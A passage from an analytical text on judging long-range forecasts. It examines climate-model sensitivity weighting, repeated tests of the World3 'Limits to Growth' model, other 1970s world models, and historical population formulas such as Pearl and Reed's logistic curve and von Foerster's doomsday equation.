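By the time the IPCC prepared its 2021 report, studies had found that the most sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and that those tested on the last ice age also had trouble reproducing its climate. A major review combined such evidence with research on physical processes and concluded that very high sensitivities were unlikely. The IPCC put the likely range at 2.5 to 4°C. It stopped treating all models as equally credible and based its main temperature projections on three studies that weighted models by how well they matched past warming,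 and on a simple model that used the IPCC's best estimate of sensitivity.

The IPCC's adjustment lowered projected warming for 2100 by 0.2 to 0.7°C compared with the plain average of the models, depending on the scenario. That is 15 to 29 percent less warming relative to 2015–2020. But the IPCC provided adjusted figures only for global temperature and sea level, so researchers who needed projections of local rainfall or heatwaves still had to use the models directly.

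Zeke Hausfather, who also led the study of old climate models, and several colleagues proposed a remedy in a *Nature* comment, *Climate simulations* (2022), and explained it in Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022). Researchers could keep only models whose transient climate response, the warming when steadily rising carbon dioxide has doubled, is between 1.4 and 2.2°C. This excludes 40 percent of the models, including some that warm too little, and gives nearly the same global temperatures as the IPCC's method. Keeping models with a sensitivity of 2.5 to 4°C also works but excludes 60 percent.

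They didn't want anyone to delete the hot models, which are useful for studying unlikely but severe outcomes. Screening can also remove models that are too sensitive but still simulate regional climate well. Projected drought in the southwestern United States, for example, has little to do with a model's sensitivity. They suggested instead examining each model's results at the point when its simulated world has warmed by, say, 2°C, whenever that happens. This method uses every model but doesn't predict when warming will reach 2°C.

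Schmidt and colleagues point out that if only some centres have tuned their models to a measure, weighting by that measure favours those models, though their physics may be no better. Weighting by past warming would favour the Hamburg model, for example, because its makers aimed to match that warming. Evidence from the ice age is less open to this objection, as few centres are likely to have tuned to it.

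Researchers have since handled the hot models in different ways. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* (2023) uses levels of warming instead of dates. *Continental United States climate projections based on thermodynamic modification of historical weather* (2023) keeps four high-sensitivity and four low-sensitivity models as separate groups. Some researchers still use every model with the data they need, as in *Coarse climate model grids underestimate coastal humid-heat extremes* (2026), which studied the effect of grid size, where screening mattered less. The unscreened models remain public, so anyone scoring these projections in 2050 can include the hot ones.

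### Whether a fit that modellers aimed for is evidence

As in several models from the 1970s, errors that cancel out can produce a match with past warming. To show how, Hourdin and colleagues' approximation is useful. With the signs rearranged, it is:

warming so far = F ÷ (κ + α)

F is the net heating influence of human and natural causes, κ is the heat the deep ocean takes up per degree of warming, and α is the extra heat the Earth loses to space per degree. A smaller α means a higher sensitivity. Suppose κ is 0.7 in two models. One has an α of 1.4 and an F of 1.7, so it warms by 0.8°C. The other is twice as sensitive, with an α of 0.7, but it assumes more cooling from air pollution. Its F is only 1.13, so it also warms by 0.8°C. If greenhouse gases then add 3 watts per square metre, the first model warms by a further 1.4°C and the second by 2.1°C.

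More detailed evidence can sometimes distinguish between such models. Mauritsen and Roeckner found that a highly sensitive model with strong cooling from pollution would have been too cold in the second half of the twentieth century. Modellers at GFDL, an American government laboratory, found after finishing one model that they could have matched past warming better, but only by letting cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size than measurements support.

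Philosophers disagree about how much a model's fit to data counts as evidence when the modeller adjusted the model to achieve it. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober, in *Prediction versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), defend a moderate preference for successful prediction over fitting known data. A model adjusted to fit known data may have fitted accidental features of the data as well as the real pattern, which would make it do badly on new data. Successful prediction is a sign that the model has not overfitted in this way. But if readers can see how the modeller built the model and guarded against overfitting, prediction may have no further advantage.

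Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl, in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (2013), argue that the same data can legitimately be used both to tune a model and to support it. On their Bayesian view, data favour the model that makes them more probable, averaged over all the settings that seemed plausible beforehand. If 60 percent of one model's plausible settings match the data and only 10 percent of another's do, the data favour the first by 6 to 1, even though both models match after tuning. Calculating this ratio requires knowing how many settings failed, which modellers who tune by hand rarely publish.

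The Stainforth experiment did keep the failures, and its results fit the Bayesian view better. Overfitting is not the main worry, because nobody adjusted the individual versions to match observations, although the original model had been tuned. All of the versions matched the average present climate about as well as other leading models did. But they included versions with sensitivities of 2°C and 11°C, so the match is almost no evidence of which sensitivity is right. Schmidt and Rahmstorf (2005), in *11ºC warming, climate crisis in 10 years?*, made this criticism within days. The test used only annual averages, and they expected most of the extreme versions to fail on the seasons. An ice age would be an even harder test, since a sensitivity of 6°C would mean either the causes of the last one were half as strong as scientists thought or the cooling was twice as large. The IPCC's later range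 supports their doubts about the extreme versions.

Hitchcock and Sober's concern applies more directly to the Hamburg model. In 2014 its makers changed the model to match the warming that had already occurred, so the close fit is weak evidence that its sensitivity is right. The warming since then can test the model because they could not have tuned it to match.

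## Refitted models and lists of scenarios: The Limits to Growth

Later data can fairly test a published model only if readers know beforehand which output is the forecast and nobody changes the model before the data arrive. World3, the computer model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, only partly meets these conditions. Its makers published a list of scenarios instead of one forecast, and they and others have since revised the model. Researchers have compared World3 with later data at least four times. They all thought the model had done well, but between them they picked three different scenarios as the best match.

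### How World3 works

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built World3 for the Club of Rome, a private international group that wanted to influence how the world handles its long-term problems. *Groping in the Dark* (Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann, 1982) describes World3 as a model that treats the world as a single region with five connected sectors: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. Donella Meadows co-wrote both that book and *The Limits to Growth* (1972).

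Population and capital would each grow exponentially if nothing limited them, because more people have more children and more factories produce more goods to invest in new factories. The other three sectors limit this growth. Farmland is finite, pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests, and industry uses up nonrenewable resources.

In the model, resources cost more to extract as they run out. Industry spends 5 percent of its capital on extraction until about half of the resources are gone. The share then climbs steeply, reaching 60 percent when a quarter remains. That leaves less capital for factories and farms, so industrial output falls, food becomes scarce and deaths rise. Because some effects arrive only after decades, population and industry can grow past the level the world can support and then shrink. The Limits to Growth calls this pattern overshoot and collapse.

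World3 covers 1900 to 2100, and its makers calibrated it to data for 1900 to 1970. The 1972 book presented twelve scenarios, or fourteen by Meadows and colleagues' count. The best known, the standard run, keeps the relationships of 1900–1970 unchanged and ends in collapse around the middle of the 21st century, mainly because resources run short. In the comprehensive technology scenario, resources are practically unlimited, land yields double and industry cuts pollution by three-quarters. These changes delay the collapse until late in the century. The stabilised world scenario adds social changes, such as two-child families and a shift from goods to services, and avoids collapse.

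*The Limits to Growth* described its graphs as predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word" that showed tendencies, not exact values for particular years. But it also made a testable projection that if growth trends continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, by 2072, and the most probable result would be a sudden decline in population and industry.

Many critics have judged *The Limits to Growth* by a forecast it doesn't contain. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, found journal articles, teaching materials and a United Nations report claiming that the book had predicted a collapse by 2000. In all of its scenarios, the world economy is still growing in 2000. A track record compiled from reputations would count the book's model, World3, as a failure decades before its main projection is due.

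### Three scenarios and thirty years of data

Turner, who worked at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared the three scenarios above with data for 1970 to 2000 on the eight variables plotted in the book. Several variables, such as "persistent pollution", have no exact counterpart in official statistics, so he used proxies. The table shows how far each scenario was above or below the data in 2000, with a range where he used more than one proxy or estimate.

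| Variable | Data | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilised world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | UN figures | 0% | 0% | −25% |
| Birth rate | UN figures | +15% | +5% | −30% |
| Death rate | UN figures | +40% | −10% | 0% |
| Services per person | Electricity use, literacy | −5 to +30% | +35 to +80% | +45 to +90% |
| Food per person | Calories supplied | −5% | +100% | +25% |
| Industrial output per person | UN production index | +5% | +35% | +10% |
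| Resources remaining | High and low estimates for fossil fuels | −25 to −5% | 0 to +30% | −10 to +20% |
| Pollution | Carbon dioxide above its 1900 level | +15% | −55% | −55% |

He summarised the whole period with the normalised root mean square deviation, squaring the errors at five-year intervals, averaging the squares, taking the square root, and dividing by the average observed value. By this measure, the standard run was off by less than 20 percent on every variable except the death rate. The other two scenarios did clearly worse overall.

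The standard run deserves credit for this, because the book published its curves decades earlier and presented it as the course the world would take without major changes. For example, observed pollution in 2000 was 2.7 times its 1970 level, and the standard run projected about 3.1 times. A "no change" baseline would have missed by 1.7 and the standard run missed by 0.4, which gives the standard run a skill score of 0.76. The other two scenarios score only 0.13. A baseline that continued the trend of the 1960s would probably have been harder to beat, but Turner compared the scenarios only with the data and with each other.

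Some of the agreement came from errors that cancelled out. The standard run got population right although its birth rate was 15 percent too high and its death rate 40 percent too high. Births are more than twice as common as deaths, so the two errors added and removed about the same number of people. The gap between the standard run and the data was also growing, which a comparison of levels doesn't show. By 2000, pollution in the standard run was rising 80 percent faster than in the data, and resources were running down at least 80 percent faster.

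By 2000 the three scenarios had moved far enough apart on food and pollution for the data to distinguish between them, but the data could not yet test the collapse, because the two mechanisms that could end growth had barely started to operate. By Turner's estimates, between 76 and 91 percent of fossil fuel resources remained, while extraction in World3 becomes expensive only when about half are gone. Pollution was at two to three times its 1970 level, and in the model it must reach forty times the 1970 level to shorten lives by 10 percent.

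Turner argued that a serious flaw in one part of World3 would have spread through the model's many connections and worsened its fit to the data elsewhere. That is a reasonable defence of the parts that were active between 1970 and 2000, but a flaw in how the model handles scarce resources or heavy pollution could not have spread by then. Turner acknowledged that full confirmation would require either the collapse itself or good independent evidence for the model's thresholds.

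### When the best match changes

Turner's *On the Cusp of Global Collapse?* (2012) extended the comparison to 40 years and again found the standard run closest. The next comparison, Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021), had a different result. It used data available in 2019 and a newer version of World3, from a 2004 update of the book. Herrington summarised her findings in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021).

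Herrington tested the three scenarios that Turner had used and a fourth that starts like the standard run but with twice the resources. This double-resources scenario also ends in collapse, because the extra resources allow growth to continue until pollution ruins harvests and health. She added human welfare and the ecological footprint (a measure of human demands on nature) to Turner's eight variables. She used error measures much like his, namely a normalised root mean square error and the differences in value and rate of change.

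The double-resources and comprehensive technology scenarios came closest to the data, the standard run was in between, and the stabilised world was furthest away. The first two matched about equally well because on several variables they separate significantly only after 2020. In the 2004 version, comprehensive technology leads to a moderate decline and double resources to a collapse, so the data left open which of these outcomes to expect.

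Herrington took the data's fairly close match with all four scenarios as a sign that the model was accurate, and wrote that she knew of no other model that had forecast so well over several decades. But if four different futures all fit the data, the fit does little to show which one is coming. The version she tested was also only about 15 years old. World3's makers had revised the model in 1992, when they changed seven parameters, and again in 2004, so a match with data from before 2004 is a hindcast.

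The two studies also used different versions of the model and some different data, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in the best match came from real-world events. The ranking can easily change even when the version stays the same. A later study that used several of Herrington's data sets found that the standard run matched slightly better than double resources.

### How a list of scenarios raises the chance of a match

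Some scenario is always closest to the outcome, even if all of them are poor. A fairer test is whether any scenario comes within a set distance of the outcome, though a longer list is more likely to include one that does.

Suppose that an outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 150, and that a scenario fits if it is within 10 of the outcome. A single scenario at 100 fits 20 percent of the time. Modellers usually space additional scenarios out to cover different possibilities. With three scenarios at 70, 100 and 130, one fits 60 percent of the time. With five at 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140, at least one always fits, so a match shows no skill.

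Requiring one scenario to fit several variables makes the test much harder. With two unrelated variables, each scenario covers only 4 percent of the possible combinations, so five cover at most 20 percent. The standard run's match on most of eight variables was therefore some evidence of forecasting skill. But many of those variables rise together, both in World3 and in the real world, so matching them is easier than matching the same number of unrelated variables.

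Modellers can prevent the problem by saying beforehand how likely each scenario is. If they give four scenarios equal probability and one matches, the model deserves a quarter of the credit it would have deserved if they had predicted that scenario alone. With twelve scenarios, it deserves a twelfth. *The Limits to Growth* gave no probabilities but did single out the standard run, so Turner's result should be discounted only modestly. Herrington's should be discounted more, because nobody had named double resources or comprehensive technology in advance as the expected course. The emissions scenarios that climate researchers use present the same difficulty.

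### Fitting World3 to the data again

In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues refitted the model instead of choosing among existing scenarios. They started from the double-resources scenario in the 2004 version and chose 35 parameters for a computer program to adjust. The program varied one parameter at a time, at first between 50 and 150 percent of its original value, and kept the value that gave the lowest total error. It then repeated the process many times.

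The total error combined the errors for eight data series, most of them covering about 50 years. Nebel and colleagues gave the most weight to population, somewhat less to food, human welfare and ecological footprint, and half as much as population to each of the others. They compared yearly growth rates instead of levels where the model and the data used different units. Refitting cut the total error to 0.2719, compared with 0.3318 for the standard run and 0.3474 for the double-resources scenario.

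| Variable | Data | Error of standard run | Error after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | World Bank figures | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| Industrial output | Growth of industrial production | 0.806 | 0.474 |
| Pollution | Growth of carbon dioxide concentration | 0.675 | 0.337 |
| Services per person | Growth of an education index | 0.929 | 0.619 |
| Ecological footprint | Published footprint estimates | 0.462 | 0.343 |
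| Food per person | Growth of calories supplied | 1.059 | 1.108 |
| Resources | Fossil fuel use | 0.703 | 0.757 |
| Human welfare | UN Human Development Index | 0.089 | 0.178 |

Five variables fitted better and three fitted worse. The error for human welfare doubled. The worse fit for resources matters more, because running out of resources causes the collapse in the refitted model. The fit for food was poor both before and after refitting. An error above 1 means that the typical mistake in the yearly growth rate was larger than the average growth rate. A baseline that always predicted no growth would score 1 or a little more, so World3 may predict food no better than that baseline.

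The program kept only changes that reduced the total, so a lower total was almost guaranteed. With 35 adjustable parameters and eight smooth series, a reduction of 18 percent from the standard run is weak evidence that the model's structure is right. Some of the new values suggest that the program was compensating for faults elsewhere. The share of potential workers who take part in the labour force rose from 75 percent to an impossible 102 percent. The delay before pollution takes effect grew from 20 years to more than 110, which made pollution peak about half a century later.

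The data also did not determine how many resources the world started with. When Nebel and colleagues began the search from the standard run's figure or from half of it, the program ended close to the standard figure. When they began from double, the result was 30 percent above the standard figure and had a slightly lower total error. They acknowledged that the program might have missed better combinations.

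Refitting is a sensible way to improve a model for use today, but the refitted model needs a new track record. Its match with the past 50 years is a hindcast, and the 1972 version's successes came from parameter values that the new version no longer uses. Nebel and colleagues could have tested their method by fitting only the data up to 2000 and checking it against the following two decades. They used all the data for fitting, so the test of their version began in 2023. The table shows how much data each comparison had that was newer than the model.

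| Comparison | Version of World3 | Newer data | Closest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner, 2008 | 1972 | 30 years | Standard run |
| Turner, 2012 | 1972 | 40 years | Standard run |
| Herrington, 2021 | 2004 | About 15 years | Double resources and comprehensive technology |
| Nebel and colleagues, 2023 | 2004 | Over 15 years | Standard run, narrowly |
| Nebel and colleagues, 2023 | Refitted | None | Does not apply |

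No single version of World3 has a half-century record in these studies, but someone who combined these rows could say that World3 has matched events for that long.

### Whether the overshoot pattern is evidence

Defenders of World3 reply that its important result is the pattern of overshoot and collapse, not the exact numbers. This pattern appeared in the original model, in its makers' tests with altered parameters, and in every refitted version that Nebel and colleagues tried.

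This does answer one old criticism, that the collapse depends on a few arbitrary numbers, since it occurs across a wide range of values. But the pattern persists mostly because of the equations. World3 combines self-reinforcing growth with finite resources and long delays, and technology can expand the limits only at rising cost. Meadows and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that the team included limits in its definition of the problem from the start. If almost any plausible parameters lead to a collapse, finding one after refitting adds very little to the case for expecting one.

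The strongest objections concern World3's equations. Economists complained that the model gave too little weight to rising prices, which encourage people to save scarce materials and find substitutes. Refitting cannot answer this objection because it changes the parameters and keeps the same equations. Data from a period of real scarcity could answer it by showing whether extraction costs drag down the rest of the economy as steeply as they do in the model.

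Nebel and colleagues consider the relationships in World3 valid only while the main variables are rising, because a collapse would change how societies work. On that view, the model might indicate when growth will stop, but not what happens afterward.

The predicted date of collapse has also changed. In 2008 Turner placed the standard run's collapse around the middle of the century. In 2012 he wrote that the strain on energy and capital in that scenario led to global collapse by about 2015. In his 2014 University of Melbourne paper, *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, he expected the early stages soon. Herrington put the start of the standard run's collapse at about 2030, and Nebel and colleagues put theirs between 2024 and 2030. Some of these differences may come from what each writer counts as the start, since industrial output falls before population does. Still, Nebel and colleagues saw slower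 growth in industrial production but no turning point as late as 2023, so the collapse predicted for about 2015 did not happen. A forecast of "collapse" is hard to score unless its author says which variable must fall, how far, and by when.

### The other world models of the 1970s

Other modellers built competing models to World3, some specifically to refute it. Meadows and colleagues describe six of these models, which teams presented at conferences of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria between 1974 and 1977.

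| Model | Purpose | Example of a projection | Status around 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesarovic–Pestel (United States and West Germany) | Let officials try out policies | Starting a population policy in South Asia in 1995 instead of 1990 could mean 150 million more child deaths | In use, after at least six revisions |
| Bariloche (Argentina) | Show that a fairer world could meet everyone's basic needs | Latin America meets them in the early 1990s and Africa in 2008, but Asia falls short | No team left |
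| MOIRA (Netherlands) | Explain hunger and compare food policies | 740 million people are short of food in 2000 and 1,160 million in 2009 | Work continues with government support |
| SARUM (Britain) | Learn how to build world models | Population growth and scarce land push up food prices | Original team less active, others using it |
| FUGI (Japan) | Study industrial growth in rich and poor countries | World output grows by 4.9 percent a year from 1970 to 1985 | Expanding |
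| United Nations model | Check whether development goals were achievable | World farm output nearly triples between 1970 and 2000 | Team dissolved, three versions in use |

Few of these examples are plain forecasts. The Bariloche team asked what would happen if governments put basic needs first from 1980, and its model directed labour and capital wherever they would raise life expectancy most. A failure to meet basic needs in Africa in 2008 would not refute the model, because nobody carried out the plan. Mesarovic and Pestel left many of the policy choices to the user. The British team warned against putting much weight on any simulated future until researchers had more confidence in the data and relationships.

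The United Nations team, under the economist Wassily Leontief, chose growth rates and used its model to calculate the farm output, investment and trade they would require. In its main scenario, income per person grew by 4.9 percent a year in developing countries and 3.3 percent in developed ones, enough to halve the income gap by 2000. The team concluded that there was no insurmountable physical barrier to this growth during the twentieth century. Some magazine articles reported that this had "discredited" *The Limits to Growth*. But the United Nations model stopped at 2000, when World3's standard run still showed growth, so their results did not conflict on this point.

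FUGI included a scenario that its makers considered probable, in which oil prices rose in line with the prices of manufactured goods. In a second scenario, investment moved to poorer countries and world growth was 4.2 percent. Both scenarios ended in 1985, eight years after the team presented the model, so neither meets the ten-year minimum for a long-range forecast.

MOIRA is the best candidate for scoring as a long-range forecast. Its standard run assumed no major change in policy and gave figures for several dates up to 2009, including 480 million people short of food in 1980 and 520 million in 1990. A fair scorer would have to apply the same minimum food standard to the real data and check the team's assumptions about growth in population and non-farm income, because both strongly affected the result. When the modellers halved population growth, projected hunger fell by 30 percent on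 average.

It is unclear whether anyone has since scored these six models systematically. Turner, Herrington, and Nebel and colleagues tested only World3. In 2008 Turner called his work a relatively rare chance to check a global model against later data, and he knew of no earlier study that had done so for the original World3 results.

The models' fates are also weak evidence of their accuracy. Meadows and colleagues do not report that any team gave up because its projections had failed. The Bariloche group had to leave Argentina for political reasons, and its work in Brazil ended in 1979. The British team's modelling declined after an international project that used it ended. Most of the groups struggled for money at some stage. Even the World3 team had stopped working on global models by 1982, because it felt its model had served its purpose.

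Losing forecasts for reasons unrelated to their accuracy does not bias a success rate, but differences in fame may. *The Limits to Growth* had sold more than three million copies by 1982, while the book on MOIRA, which Meadows and colleagues call readable but not sensational, never circulated widely. The press noticed a side calculation by the Dutch researchers that the Earth could in theory produce thirty times as much food. It paid far less attention to the MOIRA project's main finding, that hunger would roughly triple if present trends continued.

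## Population forecasts that were praised while they still fitted

Population forecasts are easier to score than forecasts of "collapse", because governments count people regularly and publish the totals. But the verdict can still depend heavily on the year in which a forecast is judged. A 1920 curve for the United States and a 1960 formula for the world both matched later totals well enough to be praised for decades, then missed by a wide margin. In both cases, the growth rate became inaccurate while the total still looked right.

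### Pearl and Reed's curve for the United States

In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University fitted a curve to the American censuses from 1790 to 1910. They assumed that a population in a limited area grows in proportion to its size and to the room left for more people:

growth per year = r × y × (1 − y ÷ K)

Here y is the population, K is the ceiling it approaches, and r is its growth rate when it is still far below the ceiling. The result is an S-shaped curve known as the logistic curve. For the United States, with y in millions and t in years since 1780, it was:

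y = 197.27 ÷ (1 + 67.32 × e^(−0.0313t))

Under Pearl and Reed's curve, the population could never exceed 197 million. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst had published the same law in 1845, as Shulman (1997) explains in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*, but the data of his day were too poor to test it and his work was forgotten. Pearl and Reed's version received much more attention. The statistician Udny Yule traced the curve's history in his 1925 presidential address to the Royal Statistical Society, and *The shadow of the world's future*, a book on how many people the Earth could support, also discussed it.

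The table compares the curve with the census counts in *U.S. Population Data*. It also includes a refitted curve from 1940 and a straight-line baseline that adds 16 million people every decade, the increase the census recorded between 1900 and 1910. Populations are in millions.

| Year | Census | 1920 curve | 1940 refit | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 105.7 | 107.4 (+1.6%) | | 107.9 (+2.1%) |
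| 1930 | 122.8 | 122.4 (−0.3%) | | 123.9 (+0.9%) |
| 1940 | 131.7 | 136.3 (+3.5%) | | 139.9 (+6.3%) |
| 1950 | 151.3 | 148.7 (−1.8%) | 143.8 (−5.0%) | 155.9 (+3.0%) |
| 1960 | 179.3 | 159.2 (−11.2%) | 153.0 (−14.7%) | 171.9 (−4.2%) |
| 1980 | 226.5 | 174.9 (−22.8%) | 166.3 (−26.6%) | 203.8 (−10.0%) |
| 2000 | 281.4 | 184.7 (−34.4%) | 174.3 (−38.1%) | 235.8 (−16.2%) |

In 1930 the curve was almost exactly right, but the straight line was also less than 1 percent off. An S-shaped curve is nearly straight around its midpoint, and this one reached its midpoint in 1914, so the next few censuses were hardly a test of the bend that distinguished it from a straight line. Measured against the straight line, the curve had a skill score of 0.67 in 1930, 0.44 in 1940 and −1.7 by 1960, where a negative score means that the straight line was more accurate.

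The match in 1950 was partly luck. The curve overestimated growth in the 1930s (13.9 million people, against an actual 8.9 million) and underestimated it in the 1940s (12.4 million, against 19.7 million). These errors nearly cancelled out, so the total for 1950, 40 years after the last census Pearl and Reed used, was within 2 percent of the actual population. By 1960 the curve was 11 percent too low, and before 1970 the population passed the curve's ceiling.

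Project Rhea's *Failure of the models* attributes the failure to the baby boom after the Second World War. The timing fits, but a temporary boom can't be the whole explanation, because the population grew by another 32 million in the 1990s, when the curve allowed for only 4 million.

### A refit that made the forecast worse

Pearl and Reed checked their forecast against the 1940 census. In *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940) suggested that the forecast's error was about as large as the probable error in the census itself. They still fitted a new curve to all the censuses up to 1940, partly as "a token of good faith". The new curve had a ceiling of 184 million, and its typical error over the 16 censuses was 0.88 million, compared with 1.37 million for the old curve.

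The new curve matched the past better than the old one but was less accurate at every later census. Including a decade of slow growth in the fit had lowered its population ceiling. Pearl and his co-authors didn't claim to know which curve would do better. They hoped to comment again in 1950, but Pearl died five days before the article appeared. They had printed both curves' forecasts side by side as far as 2100, so anyone can still check the original against census results.

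They had also always said that a population would stay on its curve only if there was no "serious or cataclysmic alteration" in the conditions of growth. That makes the curve a projection, and it would be fair to excuse a miss if the conditions had changed. But they used the latest census to judge whether conditions had changed, so a bad miss would count as evidence of a change, and the curve could never be wrong. A condition is useful for scoring a forecast only if people can check it separately from the outcome, as they could with a limit on immigration.

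The censuses never determined the ceiling very well. *U.S. Population Data* gives a similar logistic fit to the counts from 1790 to 2000, with a ceiling of 443 million.

### The "doomsday" formula

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an article in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They reversed Pearl and Reed's assumption. Animals that compete for food may grow more slowly as they become more numerous, but people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might find better ways to support itself. Von Foerster and his colleagues therefore let the growth rate rise with population:

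growth rate = a × N^(1/k)

N is the world population, and a and k are constants. They fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found k to be 0.99. This gives:

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The year t includes a fraction, so 2026.87 is mid-November 2026. As t approaches that date, the divisor shrinks to zero and the predicted population goes to infinity. Each doubling takes about half the remaining time. The formula's typical error over the 24 estimates was about 7 percent.

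*Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) reports that the article became a sensation, discussed in newspapers and magazines around the world. Its formula is easy to check for the middle of 1994, when 32.37 years remained. That number raised to the power 0.99 is 31.3, and 179 billion divided by 31.3 is 5.7 billion, which matches the United Nations' current estimate for that year. The table repeats the calculation for other years. The baseline assumes that the population kept growing by 21 percent a decade, as it did in the 1950s. All figures are in billions, and the estimates are the UN's current ones, rounded.

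| Mid-year | Formula | Baseline | Estimate | Error of formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 | −11% |
| 1994 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.7 | about +1% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 | +14% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.9 | 7.0 | +60% |
| 2023 | 54 | 10.2 | 8.1 | more than +500% |

The formula was closer than the baseline only around 1994. A constant growth rate would have been much more accurate in 1975 and again by 2000.

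### What people concluded, and when

"Is Doomsday on Target?", by the mathematician James Serrin, appeared in *Science* in 1975. "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", by Stuart Umpleby of George Washington University, followed there in 1987. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists both. His title was correct, since the formula gave 4.7 billion for 1987 and the real population was a little over 5 billion. In 1990 Umpleby described the dispute between demographers and natural scientists as a scientific revolution in demography. He said demographers assumed that population would be stable, while natural scientists observed that it was not.

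In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms later found that the population was still ahead of the model's forecast in 1994, which he took as the halfway point to doomsday, but that by 2010 the data no longer supported the model. The 1994 comparison was close, since the formula and current population estimates differ by only about 1 percent around that year.

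A forecast can match the total population while getting its growth badly wrong. Moffett (1994) wrote in *Population Question Revisited* that at current rates the world population would double in 41 years, by 2035. The formula predicted a doubling in 16 years, partly because its growth rate keeps rising. Even in 1994, when the formula's total was almost perfect, its growth rate was about 3.1 percent a year, nearly twice the 1.7 percent that a 41-year doubling implies. The total matched because the formula's earlier figures were too low and then grew too fast.

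This also explains why writers disagree about when the formula failed:

| Source | When the departure began or became clear |
|---|---|
| *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) | A few years after 1960 |
| *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) | Late 1970s |
| MacEachern, in an interview with Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* | Around 1993 |
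| *End of the world in 2026?* | Around 2000 |

The population growth rate peaked in the 1960s, but the formula required it to keep rising. Real growth fell behind the formula's in the mid-1970s. The formula's total overtook the real population around 1993, and by 2000 the gap was too large to overlook. Someone who judged the formula by growth would have rejected it about 20 years before someone who judged it by total population.

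Few people were still defending the forecast as the date approached. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, called it "dead wrong", but Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, considered the formula right until the 1990s. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Javier Birchenall's reflection in *Science* covered the original article's innovation in modelling, its early successes and its eventual failure.

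### The error bound and the joke

Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs that the exact day, 13 November, was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. He also pointed out that the article gave the date an error bound of plus or minus five and a half years. On a generous reading, the forecast is therefore not due until 2032.

The formula overestimates population even after allowing for the bound. If the date moves to the middle of May 2032 and the other constants stay the same, the formula gives 8.4 billion for 2010, which is 20 percent too high, and about 21 billion for 2023. The bound only describes how precisely the 24 estimates fix the date if the growth law is right, and doesn't account for the law ceasing to hold.

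Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that their method was reliable. They wrote that Charlemagne, with the formula and the evidence of his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. But they measured these errors against the date their own formula gave. They also claimed to be extrapolating only 4 percent beyond their data, because they were adding 68 years to two millennia. In the formula, however, those 68 years take the population from under 3 billion to infinity.

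Some readers think scoring the article as a forecast misses its point. Luis Rocha, who had discussed it with von Foerster, describes it as tongue-in-cheek. Rocha thinks von Foerster wanted to show that past data cannot predict a system that regulates itself, and to urge people to limit population growth before finite resources did so. He thinks Birchenall overlooked this. In 1960, Time took the article more seriously and called von Foerster "the latest to cry extinction of the human race". But the article ends with a call for a "peoplo-stat", a way of keeping the population steady by matching births to deaths, so von Foerster evidently thought people could avoid that outcome.

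The joke accounts for the exact day and the infinite population, but other parts of the article were serious. It gave constants with error bounds, and its subtitle made the forecast conditional on the population growing "as it has grown in the last two millenia". That condition is nearly the same as the forecast, which leaves little to test. Another claim is easier to check. Von Foerster and his colleagues concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations, so food would not be what stopped growth. So far this has held up fairly well. Growth slowed mainly because people chose to have fewer children, a possibility that Cohen says von Foerster did not allow for. The article did discuss smaller families, though, and estimated that stopping growth would require roughly halving the birth rate. According to Shendruk, the global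 birth rate is now about half what it was in 1960. The formula left out the chance that this would happen without anyone designing a control system.

### Refitting the formula

Others have kept the formula and moved the date. *Hominid evolution* (2010) contains a version with a date of about 2040, which agrees well with data from before 2000. *End of the world in 2026?* gives 2100 as another possibility, if k rises to 1.17. A higher k can compensate for a later date, so several dates can fit a long stretch of past data about equally well. In an earlier study of data up to 2000, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050, and found k values of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively.

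Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, used a better method to find the date. If k is 1, one divided by the population should fall in a straight line and reach zero on doomsday. Yakovenko plotted this for data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. The line was roughly straight from 1800 to 2000 and pointed to 2030. Before about 1700, the population followed a different curve, with growth about four times slower around the changeover. So the pattern that von Foerster's group believed had lasted 2,000 years had lasted about 300, and Yakovenko links its start to the Industrial Revolution.

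After 2000 the data leave the line. Yakovenko replaced the formula with one that has a peak instead of an infinity:

N = 263 billion ÷ √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

The new formula is almost the same as the old one long before 2030, but the added 32² keeps the divisor above zero near that year. In the full version of the formula, the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062.

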